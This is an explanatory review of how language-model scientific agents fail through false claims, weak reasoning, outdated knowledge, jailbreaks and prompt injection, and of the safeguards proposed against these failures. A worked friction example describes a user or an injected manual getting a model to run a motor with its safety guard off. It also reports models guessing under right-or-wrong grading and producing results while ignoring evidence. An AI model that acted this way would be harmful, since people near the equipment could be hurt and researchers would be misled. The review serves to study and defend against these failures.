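# Failure modes of large language models in scientific agents: factual errors, jailbreaks and weak scientific reasoning

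## How a scientific agent works and where its language model can fail

A scientific agent, or AI scientist, is a software system in which a large language model (LLM) plans research steps, uses programs or laboratory instruments to carry them out, and acts on the results. Researchers use these systems to search the literature, analyse data, propose hypotheses and, in some laboratories, run experiments. An agent gets most of its abilities from its language model, along with the model's weaknesses. The model can produce false statements that look true or draw wrong conclusions from sound evidence, and users can manipulate it into doing what its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers disagree about how much these weaknesses harm scientific work and whether the remedy is better models, better software or closer human supervision.

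### From language model to agent

An LLM is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it to predict text in an immense collection of documents, using an algorithm that adjusts the weights to reduce prediction errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey that more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, this pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During post-training, developers reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, and penalise the rest. The model also learns to follow instructions and refuse certain requests at this stage. Many current models also learn to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before the final answer.

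On its own an LLM only turns text into more text. It cannot open a database or move a robot arm. An agent adds a loop, which Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out for a programming agent at OpenAI. Scientific agents use the same arrangement:

1. A user states a goal. The software around the model combines it with standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt.
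2. The software converts the prompt into tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the model generates new tokens in reply.
3. The reply is either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request to run a program, search a database or operate an instrument.
4. If it is a tool call, the software runs the tool and appends the result to the prompt.
5. The software sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an answer instead of another tool call.

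Only this growing text carries over from one step to the next. A wrong sentence from the third step is therefore still in the model's input at the thirtieth, unless something has corrected or removed it. The text has a maximum length, called the context window. Bolin explains that when a long session approaches this limit, the software replaces the history with a shorter version, so an early reading may no longer be there in full. The complete record of reasoning steps, tool calls and results from one run is called the agent's trace, and much of the evidence on agent failures comes from people reading traces.

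Researchers commonly call the LLM inside an agent its base model, and the software around it the scaffold. (Some publications reserve "base model" for the network as it stands straight after pre-training, which is a narrower use.) The scaffold formats prompts, routes tool calls and keeps the history. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, put the division into a formula. In simplified notation it is

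π(a | s) = f( π₁(a | s), π₂(a | s) )

where s is the task prompt plus the history so far, a is a possible next action, and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes that action. The base model contributes π₁ and the scaffold π₂. Tools do not appear on the right-hand side, because the formula treats them as part of the environment in which the agent acts.

### The five parts and what drives them

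*Risks of AI scientists* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into five parts: the model, planning, action, external tools, and memory and knowledge. Planning breaks the goal into smaller tasks. Action turns the next task into calls to the external tools, which are databases, simulation packages and machines. Memory stores earlier results and supplies documents through retrieval, which fetches outside text and adds it to the model's input.

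The model generates most of the content of these parts, including the plan and each tool call. A literature search returns whatever matches the model's query. Even a perfectly accurate instrument measures only what the tool call specifies, and its reading affects the outcome only through the model's next output.

Ríos-García and colleagues measured how much more the model matters than the scaffold. They ran three models in two scaffolds across eight scientific domains, with more than 25,000 runs, and fitted a statistical model to the successes and failures. The base model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance they could explain, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. The two scaffolds differed mainly in the format of the model's tool calls, so the 1.5% doesn't measure what a more elaborate scaffold would contribute.

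*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) covers a wider range of scaffolds, analysing 166 runs of coding agents on a standard test of software repair. Among the runs where each model was tested in at least two scaffolds and each scaffold with at least two models, the model accounted for 81% of the variance in ability and the scaffold for 14%. Across all 166 runs the shares were 53% and 38%, but most of those runs used a model and a scaffold that appeared in no other run, so the split depends largely on statistical assumptions. Coding also differs from laboratory science. Still, both analyses found that the model mattered more than the scaffold, so it is reasonable to start with the model when asking why an agent went wrong.

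### Early chemistry agents and self-driving laboratories

Automated experiments are older than LLMs. In a self-driving laboratory, software selects an experiment, translates it into a protocol for automated equipment to carry out, collects and analyses the data, updates its model of the problem and selects again. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces this design to Eve, a robotic system for early drug discovery from the 2010s. Eve worked within screening tests and objectives that people had set up in advance. LLMs raised the prospect of a more flexible controller that could take a request in ordinary English and consult a manual for unfamiliar equipment.

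*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes ChemCrow, a chemistry agent first presented in a 2023 preprint. ChemCrow connected GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to 18 tools for chemistry, search and safety checks. The model wrote out its reasoning, named a tool and supplied the tool's input. Text generation then paused while the program ran the tool and returned the result. ChemCrow used this process to plan the synthesis of an insect repellent and three known catalysts, and had a robotic platform at IBM make them. When the platform rejected a procedure, for instance because it specified too little solvent, the agent revised the procedure until the platform accepted it.

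ChemCrow also gave an early indication that tools may not improve a language model's reasoning. Four expert evaluators compared its answers with those of GPT-4 without tools on 14 tasks. They preferred ChemCrow for the accuracy of its chemistry and the completeness of its work, but gave both systems similar marks for quality of reasoning. Bran and colleagues had expected this because GPT-4 did the reasoning in both cases, and they cautioned that a tool is useless when the reasoning behind its use is flawed.

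The other agent was Coscientist, which Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, also built on GPT-4. A central "Planner" had four commands, which let it search the web, run Python code, consult technical documentation and run experiments. In the main demonstration, Coscientist had to carry out two well-known reactions that join carbon fragments. It looked up suitable conditions, picked reagents from a plate of stock solutions, calculated volumes and wrote the program for a liquid-handling robot. Chemical analysis detected the expected product of each reaction. People moved the plates between machines but made none of the decisions.

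Both systems are now dated, and GPT-4 is several generations old. In 2026, agents do much of their work on computers. King describes Google's Co-Scientist, which is unrelated to Coscientist and uses several agents to generate, debate and rank biomedical hypotheses. King also describes Robin, which searches the literature, proposes experiments and interprets the resulting biological data. Neither runs its own fully automated laboratory. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reported in September 2026 on a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. About 47% used AI tools of some kind intensively, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The survey recruited participants through online panels and may over-represent keen AI users. One Stanford researcher told Hall that laboratory automation is still mostly limited to some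 chemistry experiments.

Mistakes are more serious when an agent controls laboratory equipment. King points out that a false sentence is merely undesirable, while an incorrect command can break an instrument, waste scarce material or endanger people.

### Three different failures

A factual error, or hallucination, is a plausible but false statement that the model presents as true, such as an invented citation or a wrong melting point.

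Weak reasoning is a fault in the step from evidence to conclusion. The model can reason badly even when all the facts it has are correct, perhaps by leaving out a measurement or settling on one explanation without testing another. Its reasoning is judged against the evidence available at that point in the run.

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do something its safety training should make it refuse. The resulting answer may be accurate and well reasoned, and its accuracy can make it more harmful. A related attack, prompt injection, hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, so the user may have no part in the attack.

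Factual errors and weak reasoning are easy to confuse in a final answer, since a bad inference usually ends in a false statement, but they can be distinguished in an agent's trace. Ríos-García and colleagues had experts label 773 traces by hand, using "hallucination" for fabricated or unjustified content and "wrong reasoning" for an argument that led to an incorrect conclusion. The researchers also tested the models' knowledge and reasoning separately with multiple-choice questions. On working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, answered 81% of the knowledge questions correctly but only 31% of the reasoning questions, not far above guessing. The test had only 29 reasoning questions on that subject. In molecular simulation, the model scored 90% on knowledge and 95% on reasoning. The two weaknesses can apparently occur separately, though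 the size of the gap depends on the field.

Out-of-date knowledge is a fourth weakness, close to factual error. A model's built-in knowledge ends where its training data end, and a statement that was true then can later become false. Boiko and colleagues had Coscientist use a heating and shaking module that came out after GPT-4's training data were collected, and the agent's program used a wrong command name for the module. The agent then consulted the documentation, corrected the program and completed the run. Retrieval is the natural remedy, provided that something signals the need for it.

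### An example: measuring friction

Suppose a laboratory asks an agent to measure the friction between a plastic sheet and a steel block sliding over it. Ríos-García and colleagues also set their agents a friction task, using an atomic force microscope. In the simplest law of friction, the dragging force F is proportional to the load N pressing the block down, F = μN, and the laboratory wants the coefficient μ. A sensible plan is to drag the block at a steady speed under several loads and record the force each time. In this invented example, loads of 1, 2, 3 and 4 newtons give forces of 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.4 newtons. The readings lie on a straight line with a slope of 0.30, which is the coefficient. But the line gives a force of 0.2 newtons at zero load, where the law predicts none, and a careful experimenter would want to know why.

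A factual error could enter while the model is writing the analysis program. The sensor outputs a voltage, so the program needs a factor to convert volts into newtons. If the model generates a plausible factor that is twice the true one, every calculated force doubles and the coefficient comes out at 0.60. The points still lie on an equally straight line, and ten repetitions would agree with one another. Only a check against something outside the calculation, such as the sensor's manual or a test with a known weight, would reveal the mistake.

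Out-of-date knowledge would affect the tool call. If the manufacturer has renamed a command, the call fails, the error message is added to the prompt, and the agent can look up the new name, as Coscientist did. It is worse if an update has changed the sensor's default unit, because the old command still runs and the program misreads the numbers it returns.

Weak reasoning can lead to a wrong conclusion even when the readings are correct. The model might divide each force by its load, obtain 0.50, 0.40, 0.37 and 0.35, and report the average, 0.40. The arithmetic and the textbook law are both right, but the ratio falls steadily as the load rises, which is inconsistent with the law. The model could have noticed this, because the four ratios were in the text it received. The cause of the trend could be a sensor that does not read zero at rest or a real attraction between the surfaces, and one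 reading with the block lifted clear would help to tell them apart. Poor reasoning could also affect the plan. An agent that measured only at a load of 1 newton would report 0.50 and have no evidence of a problem.

A jailbreak enters with the user's request, before any measurement. If the apparatus has a guard that stops the motor when someone opens the cover, the model should refuse to run the motor with the guard switched off. A user who manipulates the model past that refusal may still get the correct coefficient of 0.30, but someone may have a hand in the machinery while the motor runs. With prompt injection, the same instruction would arrive inside a document, such as a downloaded manual, and enter the loop when the software appends that document to the prompt.

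## Three views of what the failures call for

A laboratory whose agent has reported the wrong friction coefficient could respond in several ways. It could stop the agent from running experiments on its own until people have tested it further. It could look for a model that reasons better. Or it could keep the model and build the apparatus so that the motor cannot run with the guard open, whatever command the model sends. Researchers have defended each response as a general policy for scientific agents. Few support only one, but they disagree about which faults will last, and therefore about where to direct effort.

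### Safeguards before autonomy

Tang, Jin and colleagues make the fullest case for caution in *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy*, a preprint from February 2024. *Nature Communications* published a revised version, *Risks of AI scientists*, in September 2025. They argue that developers must put controlling risks ahead of autonomous capability, even though autonomy could make science more productive.

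Tang and colleagues start by listing four weaknesses in the base model: factual errors, jailbreaks, weak reasoning and out-of-date knowledge. They then trace the consequences through the rest of the agent. A model that reasons badly makes flawed plans and may choose the wrong tool. Because it is trained to solve the immediate task, it gives little weight to where a long series of actions might lead. It may waste time and materials on a task it fails to recognise as impossible. The model often cannot see how its tools work, which makes their effects hard to predict. The agent may also miss or misread signals from its surroundings that something has gone wrong.

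Tang and colleagues compare the problem to code that has no syntax errors but still behaves incorrectly when it runs. A chemical synthesis can likewise follow the correct steps and still give off a toxic gas. The agent may miss this hazard, which an experienced chemist would often anticipate.

They sort the possible harms in three ways, and a single incident has a place in each:

- By the user's intent. A user may want to cause harm and ask for it directly, or may divide a harmful goal among requests that look innocent. Harm can also come out of a legitimate task, as when an experiment yields a hazardous by-product.
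- By scientific domain. The risks may be chemical, biological, radiological, physical (a robot injures someone) or informational (an agent misreads data or leaks patient records), or they may come from an emerging technology.
- By effect on the surroundings. An accident or misuse can damage the natural environment or human health. There are social and economic effects too, such as lost jobs and unequal access to scientific advances.

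Tang and colleagues criticise safety tests that measure harmlessness only by whether a model refuses bad requests, because legitimate tasks can also go wrong. They want evaluators to judge what an agent does as well as what it writes, since the same action can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

Their remedy has three parts, which they call human regulation, agent alignment, and agent regulation with environmental feedback. Under human regulation, developers would need certification, as car manufacturers do, and users would have to train and pass a test for a licence, as drivers do. Research institutions would assess projects through committees like those that approve studies on human subjects, with members who know AI safety. Outside auditors would mostly see anonymised, aggregated data, so that laboratories could protect unpublished work. Only critical incidents would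 require a detailed external review.

Alignment means getting a system to act in line with people's intentions and with safety rules. Developers can filter a chatbot's output, but filtering isn't enough for an agent, because individually harmless actions can add up to something harmful. Tang and colleagues therefore want to train agents on records of how expert researchers work, with experts giving feedback on whole sequences of actions. Such records are scarce because scientists publish a great deal about what they found but very little about the order in which they did things, the tools they chose and the decisions they made. Tang and colleagues also call for people who know both security and the scientific field to do red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

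Agent regulation concerns the agent's actions. Developers can restrict an agent to a fixed list of actions, for instance by letting it read files but not write them. The agent can test a plan in a simulated laboratory before carrying it out. A committee of human experts can approve each use of a critical tool, and other models can criticise a proposed step. For now, Tang and colleagues recommend close expert supervision and limiting autonomous work to well-understood, lower-risk tasks. An agent could take on more as it met safety criteria. They concede that thorough checks take time and may rule out some real-time uses.

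All of this is argument rather than measurement. Tang and colleagues reviewed other people's work and proposed a framework, but did not develop or test exploits against existing agents. They mention initial tests on chemical synthesis agents but give no results. The article therefore doesn't show how often a fault in the base model leads to harm, or how much any one safeguard would help. They also don't think their analysis applies to robustly designed agents that already have comprehensive safety measures. In the journal version, they make more modest claims about what agents can do. The preprint ranked chemical design agents ahead of most non-experts, while in 2025 the team wrote that AI scientists do not match the comprehensive abilities of human scientists.

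A laboratory can justify precautions against an explosion without an exact failure rate, but it needs one to decide how much autonomy to give up for a given gain in safety, particularly in computational work, where mistakes are often easy to undo. More recent proposals tie the restrictions to such evidence. King would increase an agent's autonomy only after it has shown adequate reliability, and would make the controls proportionate to the severity of the possible harm, whether people could reverse it, and the agent's access to equipment. An institution would also need the means to suspend the system at once and a documented safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly proposes that autonomy for agents in general be "earned rather than granted by default",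 with developers using an agent's record to decide when to relax approval requirements.

### A better model

If the faults come from the model, the most direct remedy is to change it. People who hold this view disagree about whether ordinary progress will be enough.

Ríos-García and colleagues think that developers must train models specifically to reason scientifically. They conclude from their study of agent runs that better scaffolds alone cannot repair the faults. They also argue that whether anyone is justified in believing a result depends on the process that produced it. If an agent reaches a correct answer while ignoring contrary evidence, nobody knows whether it will be right about the next problem. They contrast today's agents with DENDRAL, a program from 1965 that worked out molecular structures from mass spectra by explicit rules, so that a chemist could inspect every inference.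 An LLM's behaviour comes from statistical regularities in its training, which are much harder to inspect.

They propose training the reasoning itself. The environments they built for the study could supply the training signal, since each combines a task, a set of tools and a program that scores the agent's run. They expect this training to be slower than improving scaffolds.

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, criticize the whole way developers train and deploy these models. They accept that agents are useful collaborators but reject the claim that an agent can choose a problem, test hypotheses and interpret the results without people. Two of the five authors also worked on the study of agent runs, so the papers are not fully independent.

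Bisht and colleagues' main argument concerns the training data. Scientific papers record conclusions but mostly leave out failed experiments and the practical know-how that tells a chemist which published recipe needs adjusting. A model trained on papers can't learn what they leave out, and adding more papers of the same kind doesn't help. Post-training then rewards answers that human raters find familiar, which narrows the range of hypotheses. In their test on materials science papers, taking ten hypotheses from ten different models, instead of all ten from one, raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6. They also give a historical example. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern that broke the accepted rules of crystallography, and other scientists resisted the finding for years before it earned him a Nobel Prize. Bisht and colleagues suspect that a statistical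 model trained on the literature of the time would have discarded it.

They therefore propose that scientists publish failed experiments and that developers use them as training data. Developers would also train models against physics simulators, which can show that a prediction is wrong, and design post-training to preserve a variety of answers. An agent would keep an explicit record of its hypotheses and its degree of belief in each, updated as results come in. Bisht and colleagues exempt mathematics from most of their criticism, because a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs, accepts an argument or returns an error within seconds. In materials science, an attempted synthesis can take months, and someone still has to interpret the result.

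Others expect general-purpose models to lose these faults as they improve, without special training in scientific method. In *The Second Half of AI for Science*, Liu (2026) calls much of today's hand-built scaffolding a "temporary prosthetic" whose functions better models will absorb. Liu cites a friend's team that had tried elaborate pipelines and careful prompting to generate hypotheses for protein design. A new generation of GPT and Claude models then produced much better hypotheses with little scaffolding. Liu sees this as another case of the "bitter lesson" of AI research, the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake systems built on human expertise. This is one anecdote, and it concerns the quality of hypotheses rather than how carefully an agent tests them.

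More systematic support comes from The AI Scientist, an agent that carries out machine-learning research and writes papers about it. Its developers graded the papers with an automated reviewer and found that newer base models produced better ones. Sakana AI, the company behind the agent, calls this a scaling law and expects future versions to be substantially more capable. The Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* describes the present system as "a floor, not a ceiling". However, these grades are for finished papers, and in principle they could rise while an agent kept ignoring inconvenient evidence. Sakana AI also acknowledges that the agent sometimes has naive or underdeveloped ideas.

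Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, is optimistic, but with more reservations. It says that stronger models catch their own errors as they work, and that early scaffolds often did not transfer to later generations of models. In one of its examples, Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis. Peltz picked two candidates based on the literature and decades of experience, and Google's Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring.

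The same article also describes problems that remain unsolved. One of Co-Scientist's leaders warns that a single hallucinated claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole report. When models reason about open-ended scientific questions, their confidence does not reliably match their accuracy. Google DeepMind expects testing to be the bottleneck in most fields, because agents can generate hypotheses easily while laboratory experiments are still slow and expensive. Peltz, for example, needed tests on cells to find out which drugs worked.

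### Controls outside the model

One can also accept that the model is unreliable and look for ways to use it safely. In their review *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, since updated to September 2026, Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2025) call for a "separation between capability and permission". The model may propose actions, but it does not have unrestricted authority to carry them out physically. In the friction experiment, the model could still write a command to run the motor with the cover open, but a switch on the cover would cut the power.

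The main argument is that a check is most useful when it doesn't fail for the same reason as the thing it checks. If an agent's own model also judges whether its plan is safe, one false belief or successful jailbreak can spoil both the plan and the judgement. Kumar and colleagues conclude that safety cannot depend solely on one generative model approving another. They recommend controls such as restrictions on the chemicals in stock, lists of permitted actions, hardware limits and a separate emergency stop. Rewording a prompt cannot bypass a hardware limit, because the limit does not process the prompt.

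*Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, extends the argument to jailbreaks. A list of permitted materials still applies after someone has manipulated the model past its safety training. *Safe-SDL* also treats hallucination as a lasting condition that engineers must design around, so a laboratory that follows the framework does not need to predict how good the next model will be.

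Another reason to restrict agents is that a language model can generate any request, but a laboratory can safely accept only some requests. *Mozi* (2026), a drug discovery system, therefore gives agents permissions according to their roles. An agent that searches the literature cannot launch expensive simulations or overwrite experimental data, because it does not need to do either. This limits the damage from both mistaken plans and malicious requests, without anyone having to predict which will occur.

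Outside checks may protect the science as well as the people. *Tool Use and "AI Scientists"*, a blog post by cwagen, compares simple scientific checks with the automated tests that programmers run on code. Even the best models make trivial programming errors, and a simple check outside the model's control can remove many of them. The post also argues that specialised tools would remain useful even if future models reasoned superbly, because large models are expensive to run.

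Laboratory automation provides some precedent. Kumar and colleagues point to a mobile robot that in 2020 ran 688 experiments on light-driven catalysts over eight days. A statistical search method chose the experiments, and no LLM was involved. They suggest a similar division of labour, in which an LLM is well suited to interpreting a scientist's request or reading documentation, but less suited to directly controlling quantities on which safety depends.

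Kumar and colleagues write that an agent fails in different ways when reliable software takes over a calculation, and they do not promise that tools will make a model truthful. The agent can select the wrong tool, misinterpret a valid result, or combine operations that are each correct but make no sense in sequence. Physical limits do even less to improve the agent's conclusions. The switch on the cover, for example, would protect someone's hand, but the agent could still report the wrong friction coefficient.

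### Where the views overlap

The views share much of their practical advice. Tang and colleagues list the lack of constraints on agents' actions first among current gaps, and they call for oversight of tools as well as better-trained models. A supporter of external permissions could therefore accept much of their programme. *Safe-SDL* draws on their work and lets an autonomous laboratory do more as the laboratory builds up a record of safe performance.

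Supporters of scientific agents also want limits on the agents' physical actions. Liu thinks people will have to stop checking every step of the research but should still guard the boundary between digital discovery and the physical world. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues for developing these systems, but with explicit authorisation, audit trails and human checkpoints wherever an agent can trigger an experiment. Bisht and colleagues would leave at least one major part of each investigation, such as specifying the problem or interpreting the results, to human scientists until training changes.

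Even people who want more safeguards differ on some points. Tang and colleagues would use critic models as an extra layer of protection, whereas Kumar and colleagues warn against relying on such models alone. Tang and colleagues also expect more from regulation and access controls than from technical safeguards alone, which they fear could give false assurance.

The proposals also address different failures, which partly explains why they seem to conflict. A licence or a safety switch can prevent injury, but neither will make an agent test a hypothesis instead of assuming it. Training in scientific reasoning might, but it would not stop a malicious user, who could also benefit from the better reasoning. A laboratory worried about both accidents and false conclusions therefore has reason to combine the remedies, though deciding how far to rely on each is harder.

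### The questions that divide them

That decision turns on seven questions, and evidence can at least partly settle each of them.

1. Does grounding remove false claims? Grounding means giving the model documents, data or tool results on which to base its answer. If it works well, factual errors are mainly an engineering problem and give little reason to restrict autonomy or wait for a new model.

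2. Do errors spread through a long investigation? Tang and colleagues fear that small mistakes will grow into serious hazards, while Google DeepMind reports that stronger models catch their own mistakes along the way. The more often an early error survives, the more often someone needs to inspect the work before it is finished.

3. Does a right answer show sound reasoning? Much of the optimism about general progress relies on scores for finished work. If an agent can score well while disregarding its evidence, those scores are a poor guide to how it will handle a new problem.

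4. Will stronger models suffice? Bisht and colleagues reply to the optimists that a larger model with the same kind of training would probably arrive at the same hypotheses and express them more fluently. Kumar and colleagues predict that, on chemistry unlike the training data, tools and verification will contribute more than a bigger model. Tang and colleagues go further and expect unintended harms to become both likelier and harder to detect as systems grow more intelligent.

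5. Do refusals hold? A model may turn down a dangerous request in a chat window and yet comply when a user disguises the request or when the model is working through tools. If so, protection against misuse has to come from controls on who can use the agent and what it can do.

6. Does knowledge give safe operation? Tang and colleagues expect an agent with real expertise in chemistry to recognise a dangerous combination and avoid it. The designers of *Safe-SDL* doubt that a model's command of language brings an understanding of physical consequences, and they would enforce the limits separately however much the model knows.

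7. Do outside checks work? Software limits can miss a hazard or block legitimate experiments, and human supervisors have weaknesses of their own. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that prolonged use of AI systems erodes the very mental abilities that good oversight requires. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, treats human review as one more stage of verification whose reliability somebody has to establish. A supervisor who approves a result without seeing the relevant data can make an untested claim look as though a person has verified it.

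## Why models state false things, and whether documents and tools prevent it

The causes of false statements determine how far documents and tools can prevent them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pre-training leaves models without reliable knowledge of rare facts, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward models for guessing at them. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version with new experiments, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in April 2026.

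The 2025 paper opens with a test in which the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

### Errors on rare facts

During pre-training, a model learns to assign a probability to any piece of text. It learns spelling and grammar well because their patterns recur throughout the training documents. A person's birthday follows no such pattern, so if the documents mention it only once or not at all, the model can't work it out from the rest of the text. But the model has learned that a date follows the words "was born on", so it generates a date anyway. False statements in the training documents add to the errors, but Kalai and colleagues prove that errors would arise even if every document were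 true.

Their proof compares generating statements with a task that sounds easier, telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true and come from the same source as the training text, while the other half come at random from all the plausible false ones. A language model can take this quiz if we count a statement as accepted whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The theorem is

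err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the probability that the model generates a false statement, err_iiv is its error rate on the quiz ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of true text that those statements make up.

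The factor of two follows from the two ways the model can get the quiz wrong. When the model accepts a false statement, it generates that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, but the statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation errors as to the quiz errors. When the model rejects some true statements, good calibration means that all the rejected statements together get about as much probability as they have in true text. The true ones can account for only a little of this, at most |V|/|E|, because each is below the threshold, so the rest must go to false statements.

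With birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If a birthday is missing from the training documents, the model can do no better than chance at telling the right date from a wrong one, and almost any date it generates will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues also derive a rough lower bound on the error rate for such arbitrary facts after pre-training, which is the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. The bound builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much is missing from a sample, since a sample with many items seen only once is probably missing many others. Country capitals appear constantly in training data, and models rarely get them wrong.

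Invented scientific references partly fit this account. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on psychiatric disorders and invented 35 of its 176 references. It invented one of 35 in a general review of major depression, but 11 of 24 in a specialised review of binge eating disorder. For body dysmorphic disorder, however, it invented a larger share in the general review (10 of 31) than in the specialised one (4 of 17), so how specialised a topic is cannot fully explain the invented references.

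In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues point out that references should be easy for models under their rule. Researchers publicise their papers on web pages and CVs, so few references should appear only once in the training documents. They suggest that models still get references wrong because a neural network stores titles poorly, and that a database filled from the same documents would be more reliable.

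False statements are not inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic, and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never produce one. The theorem applies to models whose probabilities match the frequencies in their training text, and post-training can make the probabilities diverge from those frequencies by teaching a model to abstain.

### Why tests reward guessing

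The second half of the argument is about why post-training hasn't solved the problem. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. If that chance is 1%, the expected score is 0.01 points, compared with zero for abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and setting the penalty to match. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs t/(1 − t), and abstaining earns 0. If the model's probability of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

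p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. The table works through the case of a model that is 60% sure.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

In a review of ten influential tests, including tests of graduate-level science and software repair, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

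Ranking models by accuracy alone can hide large differences in how often they give wrong answers, as a comparison of two OpenAI models in the *Nature* version shows. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%, so o4-mini would rank first. But o4-mini answered 76.8% incorrectly, against 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most of the questions. When the researchers told both models that abstaining would earn nothing, GPT-5-mini guessed too and scored slightly higher than o4-mini, 21.8% to 20.2%.

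Kalai and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers. Gemini's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, for example, but its score rose from 0.43 to 0.52 under a one-point penalty for wrong answers. When the question stated the scoring rule, this remedy improved every model's score at every penalty. Without the remedy, all four scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

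This experiment shows that accuracy scores can make a more careful model look worse. Nobody trained a model under the new scoring, so it's still a prediction that changing the tests would lead to models that make up fewer facts. Kalai and colleagues note that under right-or-wrong grading, even a model that can search gains by guessing whenever its search turns up no clear answer.

### Replacing memory with evidence

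If false statements come mainly from facts the model has learned poorly, supplying those facts should prevent many of these errors. An agent can look up a melting point in a database instead of generating one, and a program can calculate a property that the model would otherwise estimate from the wording of similar texts. Coscientist's corrected command for the heating module is one example.

Many chemical facts can be calculated instead of recalled from memory. Cook and Masala (2026), in *Trustworthy Molecular AI*, had three small language models describe 451 antibacterial and antimicrobial compounds. Meta's LLaMA identified acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, as formaldehyde, in text that received a perfect score for grammar. To check the descriptions, the researchers used software built on RDKit, a free chemistry program. It extracts claims from the text, such as "contains a hydroxyl group",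 computes whether the compound's structure has that feature, and marks each claim as verified or hallucinated. It also compares chemical terms with the entries in DrugBank, a database of medicines.

Cook and Masala also compared the models' figures for logP, a measure of how a substance divides between an oily solvent and water. The figures from TxGemma, a Google model for drug development, differed from the values RDKit calculated by an average of 2.56. Because the scale is logarithmic, this is an error of more than a factor of 300, in a quantity that an agent could get from one tool call. However, Cook and Masala built a detector and did not measure how many errors a model avoids when it has the tools while writing. The models they tested had at most 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the models in leading agents.

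### Invented references

Much of the evidence on the effect of search comes from references, because anyone can check whether a cited work exists. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) traces this research to Walters and Wilder, who had two OpenAI models write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated.

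Newer systems invent fewer references, but the rate depends heavily on the task. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, which used guidelines for orthopaedic surgeons, found that 195 of 2,736 references (about 7%) were invented and that fewer than half of the total were correct in every detail. In cardiology, *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found no invented references when researchers asked for up to ten. When they asked for longer lists of clinical studies, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, or 17%. All ten came after the eleventh entry in a list, and nine concerned an emerging topic. The system seems to have kept filling the list after it ran out of real papers, as one would expect of a model that isn't rewarded for stopping early.

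The type of search also matters. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, every chat tool except OpenEvidence returned invented citations, usually starting with the first reply. OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool, may take its references from existing search systems rather than generate them, but its developer has not disclosed its sources.

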